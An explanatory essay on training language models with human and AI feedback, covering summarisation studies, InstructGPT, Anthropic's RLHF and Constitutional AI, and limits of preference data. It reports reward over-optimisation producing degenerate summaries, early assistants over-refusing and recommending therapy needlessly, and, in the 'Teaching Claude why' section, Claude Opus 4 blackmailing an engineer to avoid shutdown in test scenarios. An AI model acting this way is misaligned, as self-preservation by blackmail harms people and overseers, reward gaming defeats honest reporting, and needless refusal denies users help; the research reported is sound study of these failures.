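The comparison between feedback and imitation was not quite fair. The feedback models were trained using thousands of hours of labellers' work, while the supervised models had only summaries that Reddit users had written for free. The researchers say that paying labellers to write an equivalent amount of high-quality summaries would have been too expensive. The study shows that training on labellers' comparisons worked better than imitating the available summaries, but it doesn't show that comparisons are a better use of labellers' time than demonstrations.

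The improvement carried over to news articles, although the feedback models had only trained on summaries of Reddit posts, two-thirds of which were about relationships. Labellers rated the summaries from 1 to 7:

| Source of the news summary | Average rating | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model trained on Reddit (6.7 billion parameters) | 4.41 | 127 |
| Feedback model trained on Reddit (6.7 billion) | 5.25 | 175 |
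| Supervised model trained on news (6.7 billion) | 5.40 | 300 |
| Human-written news summaries | 5.54 | 314 |
| First three sentences of the article | 6.23 | 475 |

The feedback model summarised news articles almost as well as a model trained on news summaries, though its summaries were little more than half as long. What it had learned from the comparisons was therefore not specific to Reddit.

Labellers again preferred the first three sentences of news articles to the human-written summaries. This time the researchers read 20 cases in which the preference was strong, and found the labellers' reasons sensible. Thirteen of the human-written summaries left out a key point, often because the writer had assumed that readers could see the headline, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article. So for news, the odd result in Ziegler's study may partly have reflected poor human-written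 summaries. For Reddit posts, the new labellers rated copied opening sentences poorly, whereas Ziegler's had overwhelmingly preferred them to the human-written summaries. The two studies allowed summaries of different lengths, but much of the reversal probably happened because the new labellers were better trained.

### Pushing the reward too far

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far a model could raise its reward before the reward stopped indicating better summaries. They trained a series of models on an early version of the reward model, weakening the KL penalty each time, and asked labellers to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

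At first the summaries improved, as the reward model predicted. With more optimisation, the predicted quality kept rising while labellers' preference for the summaries fell, until higher rewards went with worse summaries. One Reddit user had written that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The over-optimised model's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended with a string of obscenities and "pls". All eight published examples contain the phrase "negatively effecting", even though the posts cover subjects as different as a broken fridge and a secretive girlfriend.

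These summaries still reflected the rough gist of each post, but in a style that the reward model scored highly and that no labeller had ever judged. The model had also moved much further from its starting point than the study's two main feedback models, with a KL divergence of about 250 compared with 14 and 18.

Even the final reward models had weaknesses of this kind. They nearly always detected when the roles of two people in a summary had been swapped, but they favoured longer summaries too much. When a labeller improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version about 76% of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it only about 65% of the time. The problem also occurs without human feedback, since training a system to maximise ROUGE eventually makes summaries worse too, and does so sooner than training against a reward model.

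### InstructGPT's labellers and their data

For InstructGPT, OpenAI applied the same method to almost anything a customer might ask of GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. A screening test measured how well candidates recognised sensitive content, how often their rankings matched the researchers', and how well they answered delicate requests.

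Nineteen of the contractors answered a voluntary survey. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American, at 17%. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a bachelor's or master's degree. The researchers acknowledge that this group doesn't represent everyone the model will affect, and that the labellers' choices partly reflected OpenAI's views, because OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in a chat room. Most comparisons had only one labeller because of cost.

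The training used three datasets:

| Dataset | What the labellers supplied | Training prompts | Who wrote the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | An answer for the model to imitate | 12,725 | Labellers 11,295, customers 1,430 |
| Comparisons | A ranking of four to nine answers | 33,207 | Labellers 6,623, customers 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing directly, since the reward model scored the answers | 31,144 | Customers only |

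Labellers had to write most of the early prompts because people rarely gave the original GPT-3 direct instructions. The demonstrations were less varied than their number suggests, because the researchers built several training examples from a single instruction written by a labeller. The later prompts came from customers trying an early InstructGPT on OpenAI's website. In the comparison data, nearly half of the customers' prompts were requests for writing, such as a story or an advertisement, and another 11% were for brainstorming. Only about 18% were for classification or question answering, the kinds of task that standard benchmarks mostly measure.

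Training on human feedback took much less computation than pretraining. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is the computation done in one day at a million billion operations per second.

### A small model that people preferred to a large one

In the best-known result, labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion, even when the researchers helped GPT-3 by putting worked examples before the request. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given worked examples.

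The small model was much more likely than the larger GPT-3 to do what the customer had asked, but it did not have more knowledge. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, it scored 56% when given examples, while GPT-3 scored 79%.

Adding worked examples to the prompt improved GPT-3's ratings considerably. Training on demonstrations improved them further, and reinforcement learning on the comparisons, which produced the final model, improved them again. The comparisons therefore added something that the demonstrations had not, although the demonstrations had already produced much of the improvement.

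The researchers also tested whether any collection of instructions and answers would have worked as well. They trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0, which turn existing language benchmarks into instructions. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Both models were also slightly worse than the one trained on OpenAI's demonstrations, a far smaller dataset. The public collections lacked information about what customers ask for and would be glad to receive.

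### Fewer invented facts, and some new bad habits

InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3, though not reliably so. One test, TruthfulQA, contains 817 questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, that invite a common mistake. InstructGPT gave answers that were both true and informative about twice as often as GPT-3 on this test, but the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

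The researchers also looked at tasks, such as summarisation, in which the answer should use only information from a text the customer supplied. GPT-3 made something up in 41% of these answers, and InstructGPT in 21%. This kind of invention is the easiest for a labeller to catch because the source is on the screen, so the result is weaker evidence about questions that a labeller would have to research. The improvement is still notable because the labellers' instructions during training put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness, an order the researchers reversed only for the final evaluations.

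Some of the remaining faults seem to have come from the labellers' preferences. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that the result could not be predicted accurately and depended on factors such as the cannonball's size, weight and density. The researchers suspect they caused this by telling labellers to reward humility about uncertain matters. InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several theories and credited some of them to experts. The training data contained few questions with false premises, so the labellers had little chance to penalise such answers.

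The results on offensive text were mixed. When the prompt asked for a respectful answer, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the models did not differ, and when the prompt asked for offensive text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. Labellers had mostly rewarded InstructGPT for following instructions, and it followed requests for both respectful and offensive text. It showed no less bias than GPT-3 on two standard tests.

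### What the model lost, and how the researchers got it back

Ouyang and colleagues call the damage that reinforcement learning did to InstructGPT's results on standard tasks an "alignment tax", because developers might avoid a method that makes a model better behaved but less capable. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models, with and without the pretraining text that the team added as a remedy, when the prompt included worked examples:

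| Benchmark | GPT-3 | After reinforcement learning | With pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Mixing in pretraining text recovered most of the losses and hardly changed how much labellers liked the answers. As an alternative, the researchers strengthened the KL penalty on the smallest model by up to a hundredfold. The reward fell sharply, and the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still didn't fully recover.

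InstructGPT is a counterexample to the claim about the training signal, but the researchers still needed text prediction. During reinforcement learning, they trained the model on eight examples of pretraining text for every answer it wrote.

### Other judges and other languages

A model trained on 40 people's preferences might please only those 40 people. To test this, the researchers hired a second group of labellers who had not contributed training data or taken the screening test. The new group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labellers did.

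In a second check, the researchers divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of labellers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the remaining group with 69.6%. The labellers' choices therefore reflected shared preferences as well as personal tastes. But the new labellers came from the same two companies as the original ones, so neither test shows how people with very different backgrounds or values would have judged the answers.

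The model also followed instructions in situations that labellers had barely covered. Over 96% of the training data was in English, yet InstructGPT could often follow requests in other languages. When given the French prompt about a time-travelling frog, it wrote the story, whereas GPT-3 had responded with more story prompts. It could also answer questions about code, although its explanation of the list in the short program was not quite right. The researchers give only examples of this behaviour and did not measure how common it was. They also note that the model often replied in English to requests in other languages.

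GPT-3 could already write French and discuss code if a user prompted it carefully enough, so InstructGPT did not learn either skill from the labellers. They supplied thousands of examples of how to respond to requests, almost all in English, and the model applied what it learned from them to requests in French and questions about code as well.

By 2025 and 2026, developers had kept the basic idea but changed most of the parts. They often replaced the reward model and PPO with DPO. They now use other models for many of the judgements people used to make, and automatic checks provide the reward for much of the training in mathematics and programming.

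## How has Anthropic used human judges, and what has taken over part of their work?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first large study of RLHF in April 2022, a few weeks after InstructGPT appeared. People judged how helpful and how harmful its model's replies were. That December, the company published a method in which a language model replaced people in judging harmfulness, using a list of written principles. Anthropic has since replaced the list with a long document called a constitution, which Claude models now use to produce training material for later models.

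### Two replies at every turn

For their April 2022 paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues asked crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with a model, usually one with 52 billion parameters. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and chose one, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

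The team collected judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness separately. For helpfulness, workers asked the model for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the *more harmful* reply. The team then trained the reward model to score the less harmful reply higher.

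Anthropic gave its judges much more freedom than OpenAI had, letting them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The researchers selected judges by spot-checking their writing, not by measuring how often their choices matched the researchers' own. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, researchers and judges agreed about 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In OpenAI's second summarisation study, the figure was 77%.

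The researchers went straight to reinforcement learning, without human demonstrations for the model to imitate. They started from a model that had learned to behave as if its prompt contained some sample conversations with a good assistant. They set the KL penalty so low that they thought it might be unnecessary. Even before AI replaced any of the judges, a language model wrote most of the prompts for this stage. The team took 137,000 prompts from the workers' conversations and generated another 369,000 by showing a model about ten good human questions at a time and having it write more.

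### Fresh judgements every week

The workers compared replies from three kinds of model:

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The best of several replies (usually 16), as scored by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained by reinforcement learning, updated roughly weekly | 22,000 | None |

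The weekly updates lasted about five weeks. Each time, the researchers trained the best model they could, let workers talk to it, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and then a new assistant. They did this because their reward models became less reliable at high scores, where there were few examples to learn from. A better assistant produced more high-quality replies for workers to judge.

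Workers' choices between replies from the weekly models were also harder to predict. The final reward model predicted these choices correctly 67% of the time, compared with 74% for the starting model's replies.

To test whether the new data was better, not just more plentiful, Bai and colleagues trained one assistant on about 44,000 comparisons of the starting model's replies and another on the same number drawn equally from all three sources. Workers clearly preferred the second assistant. This is good evidence that having workers compare better replies improves the assistant, but weaker evidence for weekly retraining in particular, because a third of the mixture came from the best-of-several replies. Each assistant was also trained only once.

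Collecting judgements this way was more interactive than training on a fixed dataset. A worker could ask a follow-up question about something the model had just written, and the reply the worker chose affected what both wrote next. The choices workers made one week also changed the model they talked to the next. But as with InstructGPT, the reward model did all the scoring during reinforcement learning. The weekly cycle also collected no new judgements of harmlessness.

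In a test on conversations written by professional writers, workers preferred the final assistant's reply to the writer's about 56% of the time. The researchers warn against reading too much into this result because many of the questions were easy. Feedback training lowered the benchmark scores of small models, but the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters generally improved when the prompt contained no worked examples. InstructGPT, by contrast, needed extra pretraining text to limit the drop in its benchmark scores.

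The workers weren't expected to check facts thoroughly, and they often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work. Bai and colleagues concluded that human feedback may be the wrong way to train for honesty, because judges don't penalise errors that are subtle enough.

### Why the assistant kept recommending therapy

Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. For example, the most helpful reply to somebody planning a robbery is also the most harmful. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance when tested on harmlessness, and vice versa. Reward models trained on a mixture of the two could learn both, and larger models did so more easily.

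Early versions of the assistant still became far too cautious, and some recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers think they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. Refusing is easy to learn because the model only has to recognise that a request is sensitive, and a judge will find little harm in a refusal.

The method of collecting harmlessness data made this worse. Workers always continued with the more harmful reply, so the conversations deteriorated, and after the first turn the data contained no examples of a really good response to a harmful request. The researchers wanted the model to explain its objection and perhaps talk the user out of the plan, which they called "hostage negotiation". The model could learn from the data what to avoid, but not how to respond in this way. The researchers partly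 fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning.

### Judging by written principles

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human judgements of harmlessness with judgements made by a model, called AI feedback, but kept human judgements of helpfulness. Their method begins with an assistant trained only to be helpful, which complies with many harmful requests.

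In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, and the assistant recommends an app that the researchers invented. The researchers' program then adds an instruction to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in the reply. The assistant writes a critique saying that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. The program then adds an instruction to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, and the assistant's new reply advises against the hacking.

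The researchers had the assistant critique and revise its response four times for each harmful prompt. Each time, the program randomly picked one of 16 principles, each consisting of a critique instruction and a matching revision instruction. The chosen principle could fit the prompt poorly. In an example about shoplifting, the assistant objected in its fourth critique that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, evidently because the program had picked the principle about children. Critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the first revision usually removed most of the harm. For large models, skipping the critique made little difference.

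The researchers then trained a base model to imitate the revised replies and the helpful assistant's replies to ordinary requests. This gave them a less harmful model to start reinforcement learning with.

In the next stage, that model wrote two replies to each harmful prompt. A separate "feedback model", normally a base model, received the conversation, the replies labelled A and B, and one of 16 new principles. One principle was to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers then measured the probability the feedback model assigned to A and to B as the continuation.

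Suppose it gives A a probability of 0.30 and B a probability of 0.10. Scaled to add up to 1, these become 0.75 and 0.25, and the reward model trains on both:

$$L = -0.75 \ln \sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big) - 0.25 \ln \sigma\big(r(B)-r(A)\big)$$

This loss is lowest when A's reward is ln 3, or about 1.10, higher than B's. If A were simply labelled as better, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, even if the judgement was doubtful. The researchers got much better results with the probabilities than with all-or-nothing labels.

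The researchers also had the feedback model reason step by step before choosing. The reasoning usually ended by naming one option, so the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. The researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%, so the reward model was trained to score the two replies at most ln 1.5, or about 0.41, apart. Without a limit, the final assistant learned to give more extreme replies.

Anthropic trained the reward model on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness, then ran reinforcement learning as in ordinary RLHF.

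### Did the model judge better than people?

To evaluate the result, crowdworkers talked to pairs of models and chose between their replies, making 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. The comparisons covered 24 versions of the assistants, saved at different points in training. At a given level of helpfulness, workers judged the assistants trained with AI feedback to be less harmful than those trained entirely on human feedback. Bai and colleagues plot the results as Elo ratings, which are based on how often one competitor beats another.

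The new assistants were also much less evasive. When asked how to get rid of homeless people, an older assistant refused to answer. A new one objected to the question's wording, then discussed affordable housing, shelters and treatment for addiction.

The comparison doesn't show that a model judges harm better than a person does. The researchers told the workers in the tests to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The workers whose choices had trained the older assistants had no such instruction, and the researchers believe their choices rewarded evasiveness. This put the older assistants at a disadvantage. The new assistants also had a better starting point because they had already learned to imitate the revised replies. A fair test would have given people and the feedback model the same principles and the same pairs of replies.

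Assistants trained on AI feedback for too long became harsh, or added stock reassurance to most of their replies to harmful prompts. One was asked whether white people are superior to other races. It rejected the idea, then told the user "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." The researchers responded by rewriting some principles to discourage preachy or overreactive replies. They thought this helped but didn't measure the effect. With human judges, the same correction would have required new instructions and a new round of labelling.

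### From sixteen principles to a constitution

The 2022 principles were instructions of a sentence or two each, which the researchers admit they chose in a "fairly ad hoc" way. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) instead describes in detail the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends Claude to have. Its listed authors include "several Claude models". In an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026), the hosts discuss the document, which is about 20,000 words long, and its use in both supervised learning and reinforcement learning.

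Some of the text became public before Anthropic published it. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about Claude's values that wasn't in its prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed that the company had used the document in training.

According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude uses the constitution to create several kinds of training data. It writes material that helps later models learn what the constitution contains, conversations in which the constitution might be relevant, and replies that fit the constitution's values. It also ranks possible replies. These rankings are AI feedback of the kind introduced in 2022, while a model can learn from the other data by predicting text.

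Anthropic now trains Claude's character this way too. Its alignment team describes part of its work as developing and implementing an "ideal persona" for the assistant, which covers much more than avoiding harm.

Anthropic still uses people to compare replies. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, it says that post-training aimed at the values in the constitution, and that hired workers help with "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The card's account of training doesn't give the number of human comparisons, their share of the total, or what happens when human and AI judgements conflict. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods of two other 2026 models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, as undisclosed. Outsiders therefore know that Anthropic uses both human and AI feedback, but not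 how much each contributes.

### Teaching Claude why

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence about this training. It examines a failure that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In fictional tests, a model working as an agent with tools such as email could protect itself or pursue its goal by doing something clearly wrong. For example, it might learn that it was about to be shut down and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of trials, according to Anthropic's shorter post on the work.

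Most of the data used to train Claude 4 to be helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary RLHF data from chats without tool use. Kutasov and colleagues think that in situations this data didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

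They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 extra training on different sets of text and measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime:

| Extra training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI not giving in to similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | 3% |
| A larger set of those examples (about 85 million tokens) | 1% |
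| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | About the same as the larger set |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite based on the constitution | 19% |

In the advice data, the person faced the dilemma and the AI only had to discuss it, so the data was very different from the tests. Claude wrote each reply and then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Leaving out the rewrite removed nearly all of the benefit. The researchers conclude that a model learns more from the reasons for good behaviour than from examples of the behaviour alone.

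The researchers also tried selecting the examples with Anthropic's RLHF reward model. This worked even worse than having a language model check that the AI had not given in. They believe the reward model was poorly calibrated for situations like these.

In another experiment, Anthropic trained a base model on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, all written by language models, before teaching it to chat. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In related tests, the benefits of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

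Training on dilemmas similar to a test improved the score on that test without improving the results of broader audits. Anthropic has reported perfect scores on the blackmail test for every model since Claude Haiku 4.5, but it trained that model and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on similar dilemmas, so those two models' scores are weak evidence of better behaviour in general. Even Claude Opus 4.5 had learned the description of Claude's character without fully applying it to itself, and it answered differently when researchers asked what "Claude" believes than when they asked what "you" believe.

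*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a paper by researchers at OpenAI, reports less encouraging results from a similar method. Documents about badly behaved AIs made a model behave worse in closely related tests, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. On more realistic chat and agent tests, it made little difference whether the documents showed AIs behaving well or badly. These results suggest that success depends on the details, but they don't refute Anthropic's findings, because the two companies used different models and documents.

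Anthropic's own staff are cautious too. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov's team had found seven months earlier that some training carried over to a very different test, but Anthropic still could not count on this happening.

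### What a written principle adds

The claim that only text prediction corrects a model is as false for AI feedback as it is for human feedback, because the assistant in training still learns from a score. The text prediction happens in the feedback model, a language model that applies a principle written in English and gives its judgement by predicting the next token.

The claim that language models learn only from text is true of other parts of the training. When a model imitates revised replies, or reads documents and stories about its constitution, it learns by ordinary next-token prediction. Anthropic now also uses text to teach some of what it once tried to teach through people's choices.

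The bigger change is in where the information comes from. A crowdworker can dislike something that nobody has ever written down. But an AI judgement depends on the conversation, the two replies, the principle, a few worked examples and the feedback model itself, so the 182,831 AI comparisons in the 2022 study couldn't contain any information about people's wishes that wasn't already in those sources.

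Bai and colleagues point out that the principles contain very little information. A feedback model has already learned a great deal about harm from pretraining, and a principle favouring the less harmful or less preachy reply only determines which parts of that knowledge it uses. The comparisons are still useful because a model may recognise a better reply without being likely to write it. Reinforcement learning makes such replies more likely.

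This process can be seen as passing on human judgement through a document. People chose the principles and changed the wording when they disliked the results. Those changes were feedback on the model's own behaviour, applied to thousands of replies at once. In the 2022 study, people also wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts and made every helpfulness comparison in the training data. But nobody judged most of the individual replies, which is a weakness of this view. If the feedback model misapplies a principle, it can repeat the mistake throughout the data, and a person has to notice the effects later.

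It can also be seen as a return to learning from text. This view fits the documents and stories best, since one model wrote them and another learned to predict them. But they differ from the web pages used in pretraining, because people commissioned them to change a model's behaviour and approved the standards they follow. The Claude models that wrote them had also been trained on human preferences, so earlier human judgements could affect the new text even if no person edited it.

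Both descriptions are accurate, because much of the teaching now happens through text while the standards still come largely from people. People still compare replies, but they now also write and revise principles, decide what to test, and investigate failures.

Models are starting to take over some of that work as well. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 design post-training to correct ten kinds of failure, including deception. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and giving the agents the researchers' ideas at the start didn't improve their results. The agents aimed to improve scores on existing safety benchmarks, so people had still decided what counted as a failure and how to measure it.

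## Does feedback teach a model anything it had not learned from text?

By the time people judge a language model's answers, the model has usually trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The judgements amount to far less data, but they may contain information that the text did not.

### How much the labels can contain

InstructGPT's reward model learned from labellers' rankings for 33,207 prompts, with four to nine answers per prompt. Nine answers can appear in 362,880 different orders, so a ranking of nine carries at most log₂ 362,880, or about 18.5 bits. If the labellers had ranked nine answers to every prompt, all the rankings together would contain at most

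$$33{,}207 \times 18.47 \text{ bits} \approx 613{,}000 \text{ bits} \approx 77 \text{ kilobytes}$$

A typical phone photograph is larger than that. The real total was lower because many rankings were shorter and labellers disagreed. Suppose each labeller reports the group's shared preference 84% of the time and errs at random otherwise. Two labellers would then agree on about 73% of comparisons, as InstructGPT's did, and each choice would carry only about 0.36 bits about the shared preference.

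OpenAI had pretrained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens. If that text could be compressed to two bits per token, it would fill 75 gigabytes, about a million times as much space as the rankings.

This comparison leaves out the labellers' demonstrations and the customers' prompts, which are text. Reinforcement learning doesn't change the comparison much, because the reward model's scores came from the rankings and from what it had already learned from text, so they added no new information about what the labellers wanted.

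A few bits can still change a model's behaviour a lot, because their effect depends on what they select. Picking one book from a library of a million takes 20 bits, however long the book is. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, a programming error that reversed the reward changed nearly everything the model wrote, though it added almost no information.

Feedback is much less efficient than demonstration for teaching a fact. In a demonstration, a person could write down a ten-digit phone number. The number contains about 33 bits, so a person who could only choose between pairs of answers would need at least 34 perfectly chosen comparisons to convey it. The model would also have to write the right digits at some point.

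The rankings contained new information about which answers these particular labellers preferred. GPT-3 could have learned from its training text that people like clear summaries and polite replies, but not how OpenAI's labellers would weigh a longer answer against a more cautious one. It is harder to say whether feedback also gives a model new abilities.

### Selecting among existing abilities

Many researchers think that post-training mostly selects among abilities a model already has. In their 2023 paper introducing the model LIMA, Zhou and colleagues found that 1,000 examples were enough to make a base model follow instructions well. They proposed what became known as the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training" and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people.

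The hypothesis is hard to test because "knowledge" and "capabilities" are vague. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity that researchers can estimate. They ask how long a computer program has to be to reach a given score on a task when it can use the model:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

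Here *T* is the task, δ is the target score, θ is the model's parameters and *P* is the program. If a short program works with the model but none works without it, most of the necessary information must be in the model. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit.

The researchers built programs containing a prompt, some training examples or a small set of extra parameters. They used the model to compress the prompts and examples, so text that the model already predicted well took up very little space. A token that the model gives a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten.

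Without help, three base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the school maths problems in GSM8K. A 4,358-bit program raised the score of the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. InstructGPT's labellers could have supplied that many bits with 236 rankings of nine answers, although rankings would not have supplied the same information. In English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised a smaller Olmo model's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

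Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. With an Olmo 3 model whose 7 billion parameters were random, none of their methods scored above 1.1% on GSM8K. After pretraining, the best score was 67.6%, but reaching it took a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, a program of only about 10,000 bits was enough for strong performance, and making it longer hardly affected the score.

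With the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM 3, Vergara-Browne and colleagues could get a score of at most 58.4% from the base model, even with a program of about 6 gigabytes, while the post-trained model reached 82.8%. Either better programs exist that the researchers didn't find, or post-training added something useful that the base model lacked. The post-training data for both models included GSM8K's training problems, which could explain part of the improvement. These results also concern post-training as a whole, most of which is not human feedback.

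Critics of the hypothesis, including Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert, point out that a few examples rarely bring a model to its best performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the amount of information needed depends on the target score, and that the last few percentage points may take far more than the first fifty. This makes the hypothesis more precise but also weaker, because even if a few kilobytes get a model most of the way, feedback could still teach it something important in the remainder.

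A different test keeps a model's internal processing fixed. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counts knowledge as superficial if a base model can gain it by changing only its output layer, which turns the model's internal representations into token probabilities. Changing this layer was enough to make the model's answers safe and non-toxic, but the model still did worse than the fully post-trained one on maths problems and on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions.

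Avoiding toxic answers therefore seems to need little more than using existing representations in a new way, while maths seems to need changes deeper in the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues dispute the conclusion about maths. They found that retraining the output layer took a long program and still gave poor scores, while short prompts did much better. A prompt changes what the model computes in every layer without changing any parameters. A method can therefore fail to bring out an ability that the base model already has.

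Feedback can be valuable even if it only selects among behaviours the model learned from text. A person who knows French and English but answers in the wrong language becomes more useful by learning when to use each. The selection view is most plausible for behaviour that the base model already produces fairly often, because feedback can only reward what a model writes. It is less certain for long tasks that combine many skills, where no single step is new but the base model would almost never complete the whole sequence.

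### What preferences leave out

If feedback selects among abilities, preferences may fail to identify the best one. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that this can happen even with unlimited, error-free comparisons of the current model's answers.

They describe a pretrained model as a collection of "circuits", each a different way of producing an answer, and post-training as learning which circuit to use for which request. Their evidence includes findings that base models already show some of the behaviour of reasoning models and that reinforcement learning can work well with a single training problem.

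The difficulty is that a comparison gives the order of two answers but not the size of the difference. The following example has the same structure as one in the paper. A model can approach problems in three ways but can't tell in advance which problems are hard, so it has to use one approach for all of them. The numbers show how useful each answer would be:

| Approach | Easy problem | Another easy problem | Hard problem | Total |
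|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Use a specialised trick | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Work slowly and check | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

Checking is the best approach overall, though it is not the best for any single problem. Earlier research found that standard RLHF behaves like an election in which each voter gives two points to a first choice, one to a second and none to a third. If each problem is treated as a voter, the direct approach gets four points, checking three and the trick two, so RLHF would teach the model to answer directly.

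A better algorithm can't solve this. Suppose checking were worth only 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 on the three problems, for a total of 0.5. Every comparison would come out the same as before, but answering directly would now be the best approach. An algorithm given only the comparisons can't distinguish the two cases.

The general theorem covers every pretrained model and every method of learning from preferences, provided there are far more possible requests than circuits or internal representations. For each pairing of model and method, there is some measure of usefulness on which the trained model does worse than the best model it could have become. It does worse by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of circuits, so quadrupling the circuits doubles the guaranteed gap. This worst-case result doesn't show how often real training goes wrong.

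One objection is that real judges are inconsistent, and their inconsistency contains information. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge prefers the higher-reward answer about 52% of the time when the two rewards differ by 0.1, and about 73% of the time when they differ by 1.0. With enough repeated judgements, a developer could work out the size of each difference in reward.

Zhao and colleagues reply that this works only if the developer knows how inconsistency relates to the strength of a preference, which nobody can easily check. They also prove a similar result for a version of Bradley-Terry in which the chance of choosing an answer is proportional to its usefulness. In that version, a judge chooses an answer with a usefulness of 1.0 over one with 0.5 two-thirds of the time. If the answers to another request have usefulness 0.02 and 0.01, the judge chooses the better one just as often.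 The judge's choices therefore show the ratio within each pair, but not which request matters more.

The researchers think this problem especially affects reasoning. Models that reason at length often backtrack by questioning a step and trying again. Most of the backtracking the researchers examined in DeepSeek R1 served no purpose. But the necessary checks can't be identified in advance, so frequent checking may still be the best policy. A judge comparing two correct answers is likely to prefer the one without backtracking.

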